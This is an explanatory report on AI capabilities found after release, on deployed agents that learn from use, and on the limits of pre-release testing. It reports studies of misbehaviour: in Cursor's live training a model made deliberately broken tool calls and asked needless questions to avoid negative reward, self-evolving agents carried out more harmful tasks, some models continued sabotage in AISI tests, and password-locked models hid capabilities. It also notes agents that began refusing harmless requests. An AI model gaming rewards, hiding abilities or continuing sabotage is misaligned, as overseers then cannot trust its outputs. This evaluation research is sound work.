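The best-known discovery made with a released model concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into a new list using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can also be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map.

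On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the answer is no. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3⁄2, 13⁄2) and (−1, 3⁄2, 13⁄2) all produce (−¼, 0, 0), so you can't tell from that output which one produced it. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, 1 + xy is −½, and the first number of the output is −13⁄16 + 9⁄16 = −¼.

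The map was much harder to find than to check. A polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, and a constant determinant requires more than a thousand equations to hold at once. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, was less impressed. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, he said that there are many polynomials and that machines, unlike people, can easily check them all. Tao's count is a good answer to the claim that a machine could check every polynomial, but it doesn't address the idea that a machine might try many structured guesses.

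Arno van den Essen, a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, later showed how short the route to a counterexample could have been. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) starts from a simple third component, makes the simplest choice at every step, and solves a few small systems of equations to arrive at essentially the same map. He had the great advantage of knowing that a counterexample existed and what part of it looked like, but his route uses only elementary mathematics. He writes that he had at first thought it too much to hope that an even simpler component would work, but he was able to build a counterexample from that too.

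*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how an employee with no mathematical training got Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, largely by sending messages such as "keep going". Claude had been sceptical that it could make progress, which may help to explain why prompting mattered. According to a footnote, a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. If a model gives up on famous problems because its training data suggests that they are hopeless, a tester who accepts its first answer will mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability.

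Alpöge probably used the same weights as customers, because Fable 5 had been on sale for 40 days and Alpöge credited Fable, though an Anthropic employee could have had access to others. In August, an unreleased research version of Claude raised the lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work took two sessions, about 60 copies of the model and 31 million output tokens, and included 650 failed ideas. It is a good example of what persistence can bring out of a model, but because the version was unreleased, it doesn't show whether a test of a released model had missed something.

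Fable was already known to be strong at math. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it solved 88% of the benchmark's hardest tier in Epoch AI's tests. Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier at the start of 2026. But those problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't show which open problem the model will solve next. Whether the case counts as "already known" depends on how broadly the ability is described. Blumberg said the result was exactly what he expected AI to be good at, while Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, called it amazing. Both had access to the same benchmark scores, so it seems that the general ability was known but this use of it had never been tested.

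### Old ciphers and video mazes

AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

Developers test related skills, and the hacking puzzles in OpenAI's GPT-5 card include a category for cryptography. But deciphering a damaged letter in old French is a different kind of task, and historical ciphers are not a standard part of testing before release. The timing suggests that the new model mattered, because the list had been public for years while people used older models, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only in early September. One success may also have encouraged many others to try. To separate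 the two explanations, somebody would have to give an older model the solved ciphers, the same prompts and the same six hours.

Veo 3, a video model that Google launched in May 2025 for making short clips with sound, is a better documented case. In September, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave the released model a picture as the first frame, along with an instruction, and looked at the video it produced. In one test, the picture showed a maze and the instruction was to move a marker to the exit. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. It could also outline objects in a picture and complete symmetrical patterns, though nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks.

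The researchers gave only pictures and instructions to the version available to Google's cloud customers, so the weights did not change between the release and the discovery. The comparison with Veo 2 shows that the ability came with the new model, and it went unnoticed for about four months after release. A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo 3 receives it, so the language model might have solved the maze. To check, the researchers gave some of the tasks to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it could not reliably solve them from the image. They could not rule out that the training videos contained people solving mazes, but that hardly matters to a user who wants to know what the released product can do.

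People had tested Veo 3 as a video generator, mainly on how good its videos looked. Nobody would have thought of a maze as a dangerous or even a useful test. This kind of omission may be the most common, because a general model has far more possible uses than any list of tests can cover.

### When tests overstate ability

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified grades an AI-written software repair by running automatic tests on it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, to review repairs that had passed. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human repairs. A passing repair can still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

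METR did not call this a limit on ability. The agents, from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts might remove many of the faults. The same score could overstate the agents' usefulness to a maintainer who wants code that will last for years, but be about right for someone who only needs a program to work once, as an attacker usually does.

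Naptime's results also included an overestimate. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.76 with the new tools. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended weak point that made them much easier to crash. With that weak point removed, the score fell to 0.55. The original test had therefore underestimated the model, but the improved one had overestimated it, which was discovered only because somebody read through the solutions.

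A developer may also test a stronger configuration than it sells. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity (a setting that controls how much the model writes) than its customers could choose. Erring in this direction is sensible for a safety test, but it means customers may be unable to reproduce a figure from the system card even if they do nothing wrong.

Tests can also be wrong about how a model tends to behave. For example, OpenAI discovered a new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.1 after releasing it.

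### Selection, unrecorded help and new models

People seldom announce failures, so the successes they announce don't show how often a user should expect such results. The Jacobian conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open, although many mathematicians have since worked on it with the same models. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a month of unsuccessful work on it with AI models. If a thousand people each spend a month on a different open problem and one of them succeeds, newspapers will report only the success. Naptime's scores and OpenAI's one success in 30 attempts are more informative about frequency because they include the failures.

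It is also often unclear how much of the work a human did. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, who has spent a decade using algorithms on similar problems. Bartosz Naskręcki, another mathematician, cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. As late as September, van den Essen wrote that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. The Next Web reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, an internal version of the company's Codex model found essentially the same map on its own. That would suggest the expert was not essential, but the claim concerns an unreleased model and rests on a brief statement by a rival company's employee, not a record of what happened.

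*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) gives a better record, showing exactly what the human contributed. The paper concerns a related conjecture about averages of polynomials. This conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so disproving the Jacobian conjecture showed that it was false too. The paper's human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the disproof and asked whether a small counterexample might exist. The model produced one in four variables with no human help after the first prompt. Fable 5, shown this example, then found one in three variables. The human had supplied the valuable fact that a counterexample existed, which no tester could have done before July.

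Finally, a new model may have been released between the test and the discovery. People look hardest for new uses in the first few weeks after a release, so many apparent discoveries about "AI" are the first reports on a model a month old. GPT-5 had been out for eight days when XBOW published, Fable 5 for 40 days when the Jacobian conjecture was settled, and GPT-6 Astra for perhaps two weeks when the ciphers were first broken. The discoveries about Veo 3, four months after its release, and about GPT-3's arithmetic, two years after, are better evidence that an ability can stay hidden in a model that many people are using.

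| Case | Same weights? | What tests had shown | What people added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent on a network exercise (2025) | Probably | 0 successes in 16 attempts | More attempts | Missed by a test |
| GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime (2024) | Very probably | 0.05 out of 1 on a public benchmark | Reasoning, tools, repeated attempts | Missed by a test |
| GPT-5 in XBOW's agent (2025) | Probably | No gain over o3 in OpenAI's tests, some gain in Pattern Labs' | A specialized platform | Partly missed, partly known |
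| Espionage campaign with Claude (2025) | Version not named | Separate security skills | A framework, a cover story, human approval | Skills already known, campaign never tested |
| Jacobian counterexample with Fable 5 (2026) | Probably | Very high scores on hard math problems | An expert, encouragement, an unrecorded budget | General ability already known, this use never tested |
| Historical ciphers with GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Probably | Related puzzles only | Old documents, hours of work | Never tested |
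| Mazes with Veo 3 (2025) | Yes | Quality of its videos | Pictures and instructions | Never tested |

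## Can a deployed agent gain abilities by learning from use?

In the cases above, people found new ways to use a released model. A deployed system that carries something over from one task to the next can also change without anyone looking for a new ability. Researchers call this continual learning.

### What can change between day 1 and day 30

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where they keep what they learn. A frozen system keeps nothing, so the same query has the same chance of each answer for every user on every day. A system that learns within a session keeps what it learns in its context window until the session ends. A storage-based system also writes to an external store, such as the coding assistant's notebook, which it can read in later sessions. A parameter-based system changes its own weights or other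 parameters in response to experience. Products can combine these kinds of learning, and a developer can keep each user's experience separate or pool it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all four with one expression. The system draws its output from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

Here x is the current input and z is the system's internal state, which includes its stored notes, earlier messages and weights. After every turn, the system updates z using the input, its own output and any feedback. In a frozen system z never changes, so the output depends only on x.

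Suppose a customer sends the coding assistant the same message on day 1 and day 30: "The nightly export has failed. Please fix it." On day 1 the notebook is empty. The assistant reads a lot of code, suspects the database and fixes the wrong thing. By day 30 the notebook contains a note that exports usually fail because one supplier puts the day before the month in its dates, along with the name of the file that reads them. The assistant opens that file first and repairs it in two minutes. The weights and x are the same on both days, but z is different.

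Another customer's assistant will have a different notebook by day 30, and may have got worse. One release can therefore become a different system for each customer.

### Writing notes and reusing them

A notebook only helps if the system writes down the right things. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, built a simple loop for this. The model attempts a problem with its current notes in the prompt. It then reads its own answer, judges whether the method was sound, and rewrites the notes for the next problem. With M for the notes, the two steps are

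answer = Gen(x, M)

new M = Cur(M, x, answer)

Gen and Cur can be the same model with different instructions. Nobody tells it whether the answer was right.

The loop worked best on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 (for 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11)). Without the loop, GPT-4o usually tried to do the arithmetic itself and solved 10% of the puzzles. With the loop, it wrote a short Python program early on that tried every combination. It saved the program in its notes and reused it, solving 99% of the 100 puzzles.

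Suzgun and colleagues also ran a control with the loop's detailed instructions for solving problems and running code, but with notes that always stayed empty. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Loop's instructions, empty notes | Best version with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
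| GPT-4o, completing equations | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 AIME math exam | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond science questions | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, engineering questions | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Claude's score on the AIME exam more than doubled, but the control shows that half of that gain came from the instructions. The other half was four questions out of 30. GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 did come from the notes, though a tester could probably have got a similar result on the first day by telling the model to write a program to solve the puzzles. In that case, the loop brought out an ability that the weights already supported. Claude had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic itself instead of writing a program.

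Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a serious weakness in this design. The model rewrites all its notes at every step, and as they grow it tends to summarize them. In one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens after 60 steps and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

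The paper's method, ACE, stores the notes as a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the model. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second studies the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries. An ordinary program then merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates. Because the model never rewrites the whole playbook, one bad summary can't erase weeks of detail.

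On AppWorld, a plain ReAct loop with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4%. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised this to 51.9% and ACE to 56.1%. ACE reached 59.5% when it started with a playbook built from separate training tasks. It did this without being given correct answers, because an agent in AppWorld can see whether its code ran.

Without such feedback, the notes can make answers less accurate. On a test of labeling items in financial reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% by itself. Adding ACE raised the score to 76.7% when ACE received the correct label after each item, but lowered it to 67.3% when ACE did not. Without the labels, a wrong lesson in the playbook influences later answers, and no feedback from the environment exposes the error.

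Newer models seem to get less from these methods, at least on ordinary benchmarks. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on six sets of math, coding and science problems. The models averaged 62.7% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 64.0% with ACE and 66.8% with a simple baseline that used neither. They averaged 71.0% when they could criticize their own attempts at a problem and try it again. A strong model may already know the general advice that notes like those in Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE tend to contain. The problems in these benchmarks also have little in common, so notes from one may not have helped much with the next.

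### Do frontier systems improve with experience?

A proper test of learning needs tasks that share something a model could not have known in advance. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, ICML 2026) contains six series of tasks designed this way. It differs from CL-bench, which tests learning from material in the prompt. Two or three experts reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

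In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

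A high score could simply mean that the model is good at databases. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on each question. They define the gain as

gain = (score with experience − score from fresh starts) / (maximum score − score from fresh starts)

If an agent averages 0.40 from fresh starts and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

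The simplest way to keep experience is to leave the whole history in the context window. Asawa and colleagues compared this with a notepad that the model edits itself, with Mem0 (a system that stores short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant), with ACE, and with the coding products Claude Code and Codex, which compress a long conversation as it grows. These are the average gains for the models they ran in more than one system:

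| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – | – |

Every system improved with experience, but the best one captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory. This holds in most of these comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context, and with Gemini, the notepad did slightly better. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points for GPT-5.4 with its whole history. ACE did poorly even though it was the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, compared with $18.40 for plain context with the same model.

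The averages combine results that varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database task. The best system overall, Sonnet with its whole history, learned almost nothing in three of the six series: poker, work on an unfamiliar codebase and disease studies. Chance correlations seemed to mislead every system in the disease studies.

Much of the improvement also looks more like remembering facts than acquiring a skill. In a series on radio signals, the agent has to report which channels are taken, including those whose transmitters are currently silent. It does better later on because it remembers a transmitter it saw ten scans ago. The difference hardly matters to a customer, since the repair that took an hour in January takes two minutes in February either way. It matters more to a tester worried about dangerous abilities, because an agent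 that has spent a month inside one company's network may know that network very well without being any better at attacking others.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better learner. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its whole history in context, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did. But Tu and colleagues found that models with higher initial scores tended to improve more when they got feedback on the same problem. Using feedback on a problem may be a different skill from working out which details of 30 past problems will matter for the next one.

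### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent can rewrite its scaffold instead of adding notes to the prompt. In *TTHE* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues let a model do this while it was taking a test. For each batch of tasks, several copies of the model read the records of earlier attempts, and each edited the scaffold differently. Another copy picked one of the edited scaffolds, which produced the answers for that batch and became the starting point for the next. The copies could see evidence such as error messages and whether a query ran, but not the correct answers.

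The largest reported gain was on BIRD, in which the agent turns plain-language questions into database queries. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 12.7% with a fixed ReAct-style scaffold and 48.7% with scaffolds it had rewritten. Running the fixed scaffold ten times and taking the most common result gave only 16.0%, so extra attempts explain little of the gain. But the agent was scored on each batch of questions only after it had adapted to that batch, so the 48.7% doesn't measure how well the rewritten scaffolds would do on new questions.

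Nie and colleagues also work out when such an edit helps. Suppose the new scaffold adds a check that flags suspicious answers and tries to repair them, and leaves all other answers alone. The change in accuracy is then

m × [πr − (1 − π)u]

where m is the share of answers flagged, π is the share of those that are actually wrong, r is the chance of repairing a wrong answer, and u is the chance of spoiling a correct one. If the check flags 40% of answers, 75% of those are wrong, half of the wrong ones get repaired and a fifth of the correct ones get spoiled, accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.375 − 0.05), or 13 points. If only a quarter of the flagged answers are wrong, it falls by 1 point. The agent cannot calculate this for itself, because it doesn't know which answers are wrong.

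### Changing the weights during use

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, further on a single programming problem that it found hard. One copy of the model invents practice problems related to the target, and another tries to solve them. For a target about common divisors in a list, for example, a practice problem might ask for the largest number that divides at least K items. A Python interpreter runs the solutions, and the results update small sets of added weights. If the solver succeeds on a practice problem with frequency s, the inventor's reward is

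1 − 2 × |s − ½|

This is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, so the inventor learns to set problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

This training raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, even without a way to check solutions to the target problem. The gain disappeared on problems that the original model almost never solved. Practice apparently makes an occasional success reliable but doesn't create an ability the model lacked. The training also specializes the model for one problem, so the model doesn't accumulate skill from month to month.

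At least one company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, already updates a model's weights based on how people use it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its model Composer, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights, so it can produce a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, the rewards depend on signs such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. An earlier system for Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests code as the user types, took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data on it.

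The reported improvements are small. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned bad habits from live use. It sometimes made deliberately broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, or put off an edit by asking an unnecessary question. No test of an earlier version could have found these habits, because the model acquired them afterwards. Cursor tests each candidate before releasing it, but at one new version every five hours, it could release more than 30 in a week.

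This falls somewhere between a product update and a system that learns by itself, so it is not quite the case Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss, which excludes ordinary new releases by a developer. Most deployed models still have fixed weights, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of nearly 700 papers by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026). Learning within a session is widespread. Widely used products, including ChatGPT and Claude, also have memory that lasts between sessions and files of reusable instructions that agents can load. Agents that rewrite their whole scaffold and models that retrain themselves on one hard problem are still research projects.

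### Safety results that go stale

If experience changes what an agent does, a safety test of a fresh copy may not describe the same agent a month later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) examined this with seven models whose weights never changed. To gain experience, the agents worked only on harmless tasks, in web browsers and simulated households, and stored what they learned. The researchers ran three safety tests on each model before and after this learning, and the share of harmful tasks carried out rose in all 21 comparisons.

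In the household setting, they also let the agents keep learning and repeated the safety test every 20 steps. The share rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

Stored experience makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can affect behavior by themselves. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful tasks carried out on one of the browser tests:

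| Model | Before learning | After learning | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience was responsible for the unsafe behavior. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behavior, they mostly found notes about how to get things done, with many examples of finishing a task and none of declining one. Agents behaved less safely when they retrieved more of these notes at a time, even though each note was harmless.

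Part of the decline came from greater ability rather than less caution. Some agents had earlier been rated "safe" only because they attempted a harmful task with commands in the wrong format, and they then learned the right format from their notes. This explained 39% of Claude's switches in the household test and 9% in the browser test. A safety test of a fresh copy can therefore mislead because the agent's tendencies may change and because it may become able to do harm that it previously tried and failed to do.

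Adding records of refused requests to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests too. The study also used older models, and newer ones may remain cautious more reliably, so its exact percentages shouldn't be used to predict how a current product will behave. But the experiment required only an agent that remembers successful work, without an attacker or an unusual set-up.

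A developer might try to solve this by checking each update before the agent adopts it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checks work, though for performance in simulated trading, not for safety. The agents learned from a series of market episodes and proposed changes to their own written skills. A check on a few episodes determined whether each change was accepted. The researchers then tested every proposed change, accepted or rejected, on episodes the check had not used.

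The check agreed with the later results only 55.8% of the time under a strict rule for accepting changes, and 56.9% under a loose one. The strict rule cut the rate of harmful changes from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mostly by accepting fewer changes overall. It also missed a better version 16.5% of the time, which the loose rule never did. Even under the strict rule, fewer than a third of the accepted changes improved results on the unseen episodes.

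Trading results are noisy, and a check would probably work better on software repairs, where tests give a clear answer. Checking whether an agent will refuse a rare and dangerous request seems closer to the trading case, because a handful of trials provides little evidence. A bad update may also be hard to remove later. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent may already have based other notes or rules on it, and they found little evidence on whether developers can repair those too.

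### Forgetting, long histories and narrow gains

The evidence that agents grow steadily more capable through use is weak. Lin and colleagues tested agents on episodes similar to those they had learned from and on episodes with a changed presentation or different opponents. SkillBoost, the best of nine methods, kept about a third of its gain on the changed episodes. Another method, SkillOpt, improved on the similar episodes but did worse than an agent with no memory on the changed ones. Suzgun and colleagues found that their loop worked best when problems resembled one another.

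Agents also struggle to give up lessons that are no longer true. When Lin and colleagues changed a market rule after three episodes, no method adapted to the new rule to a statistically significant degree. Asawa and colleagues saw agents stick to early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them. In the export example, if the supplier starts writing dates correctly, the assistant may follow the notebook to the wrong file for weeks.

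Forgetting seems less common than one might expect, but sometimes severe. After learning three unrelated tasks, agents did worse on an earlier task in 11–24% of Lin and colleagues' trials, depending on the method. An agent that learned nothing did worse in 24% by chance. But with SkillOpt, the worst tenth of losses were on average 70% larger than those of the agent that learned nothing. An average score would hide these large losses, which are the ones a customer would notice.

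It is less clear whether long histories help or hurt. Asawa and colleagues got their best results by keeping the full history in context, but when Suzgun and colleagues did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME exam, the model scored 26.7%, compared with 50.0% with edited notes. The older model may have been worse at using a long context, or old math problems may be less useful for solving new ones than old queries are for understanding the same database. A full history is also expensive. In the trading study, it used about four times as many tokens as having no memory.

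A typical deployed agent therefore probably gets somewhat better at its particular job, partly by remembering facts about it, without becoming more capable in general. The exceptions matter more for safety than the typical case, partly because what one agent learns can spread. Lin and colleagues gave a smaller model skills written by a large one, Qwen3.8-Max. With the best method, the smaller model improved almost as much as it did from fine-tuning on the large model's records, though two even smaller models gained little. Nie and colleagues also found that scaffolds evolved with DeepSeek helped GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. If one agent in a thousand writes an unusually good set of notes, its owner can copy the file to a new installation, which can then have the ability from the start.

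## Why can evaluators not find everything before release?

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it does the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For instance, success with a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary doesn't show that the model can translate French words. Testers can prove that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to prove that it lacks the capability, they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can list them all.

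### What 300 failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model to do something dangerous 300 times, drawing each prompt at random from the prompts that users will write, and the model fails every time. If it succeeds in a share p of uses, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model with a 1% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 300 trials. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. (For any number of trials without a success, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number.) At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 successes. The true number may be zero, but evaluators can't establish that from this test. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 uses would fail all 300 trials 74% of the time, yet succeed about 1,000 times in a million uses.

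A tighter bound soon becomes expensive. To lower it to one success in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million failures in a row. At $10 per trial, roughly the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token security runs, testing one model on one dangerous task would cost $3,000 for 300 trials and $30 million for 3 million.

The trials also have to be independent, but testers often make several attempts with each of a few prompts. If success depends entirely on the prompt, ten attempts with each of 30 prompts provide no more information than 30 trials, and the upper bound is almost 10%.

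The bound no longer holds if users later choose prompts unlike the ones tested. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains an instruction that makes the model succeed half the time, and the model never succeeds without it. The 300 trials will almost certainly miss this. The 1% bound will still be correct, because a million uses will produce only about five successes. Then somebody posts the instruction online, and users copy it into a tenth of all prompts. The success rate rises to 5%, or 50,000 successes in a million uses, although the model's weights have not changed. People who want a dangerous result choose prompts that work, so a random sample of ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what they will achieve. Statistical forecasts of rare behavior can improve on the simple bound, but they also require a sample that resembles later use.

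Real tests produce zeros that are hard to interpret. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because its tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

### Ten days and a few dozen tasks

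Outside testers usually have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days for its assessment. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This gave METR much broader evidence than it could have collected itself in that time, but Anthropic's scores cover only the configurations that Anthropic tried.

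Evaluators may also have to test an unfinished model. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using an early snapshot, and published them on November 9. Any later training by Anthropic could have changed the model in ways those tests did not cover.

Evaluators also lack enough hard tasks. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, testers can reasonably infer that it can't do the dangerous one either. METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit of this kind on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based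 this judgment partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading detailed instructions, and partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

Developers decide how much access outsiders get, and sometimes they give none. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the staff did not change its conclusions, but it warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report that Ticong (2026) describes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

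Developers have better access than outsiders, but they can be short of time too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, when Anthropic monitored that internal use. Anthropic was most concerned about long runs with network access, which are hard to examine in a day.

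Users also far outnumber testers. Ten people who each work eight hours a day for 10 days spend 800 hours on a model. If 100,000 customers each spend an hour trying new things in the first week, that is 125 times as much. An hour of a skilled tester's time is far more useful than an hour of casual use, and most customers aren't looking for anything dangerous. But customers know their own fields and have their own files, and when one finds a method that works, others can copy it.

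### Tools that appear after the test

Testers can't try a tool that nobody has written yet. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured how quickly new ones appear by tracking public software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A small program called an MCP server makes something available to any compatible agent, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the work, adds some figures on growth:

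| Measure | Earlier | Later | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | About 5,000 | 177,000 | About a year |
| Downloads | 80,000 | 14 million | About a year |
| Share of use that involves tools for taking action | 27% | 65% | November 2024 to February 2026 |
| Servers that can make payments | 46 | Over 1,200 | January 2025 to January 2026 |
| Share of new servers written with detected AI help | 6% | 62% | January 2025 to February 2026 |

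The total grew by an average of nearly 500 tools a day. If a developer had tested a model at the start of that year and customers were still using it at the end, about 97% of the tools available to them would have been newer than the test. Customers can also combine tools. The tools in Stein's collection form almost 16 billion possible pairs, though few would be worth trying.

These numbers overstate the problem somewhat. Stein counted published tools and downloads, but could not see whether agents used the tools people downloaded. Many of the tools probably do much the same thing. A tester who gives the model a browser and a command line has covered much of what narrower tools do, and general-purpose tools of this kind made up half of all downloads by the end of the period.

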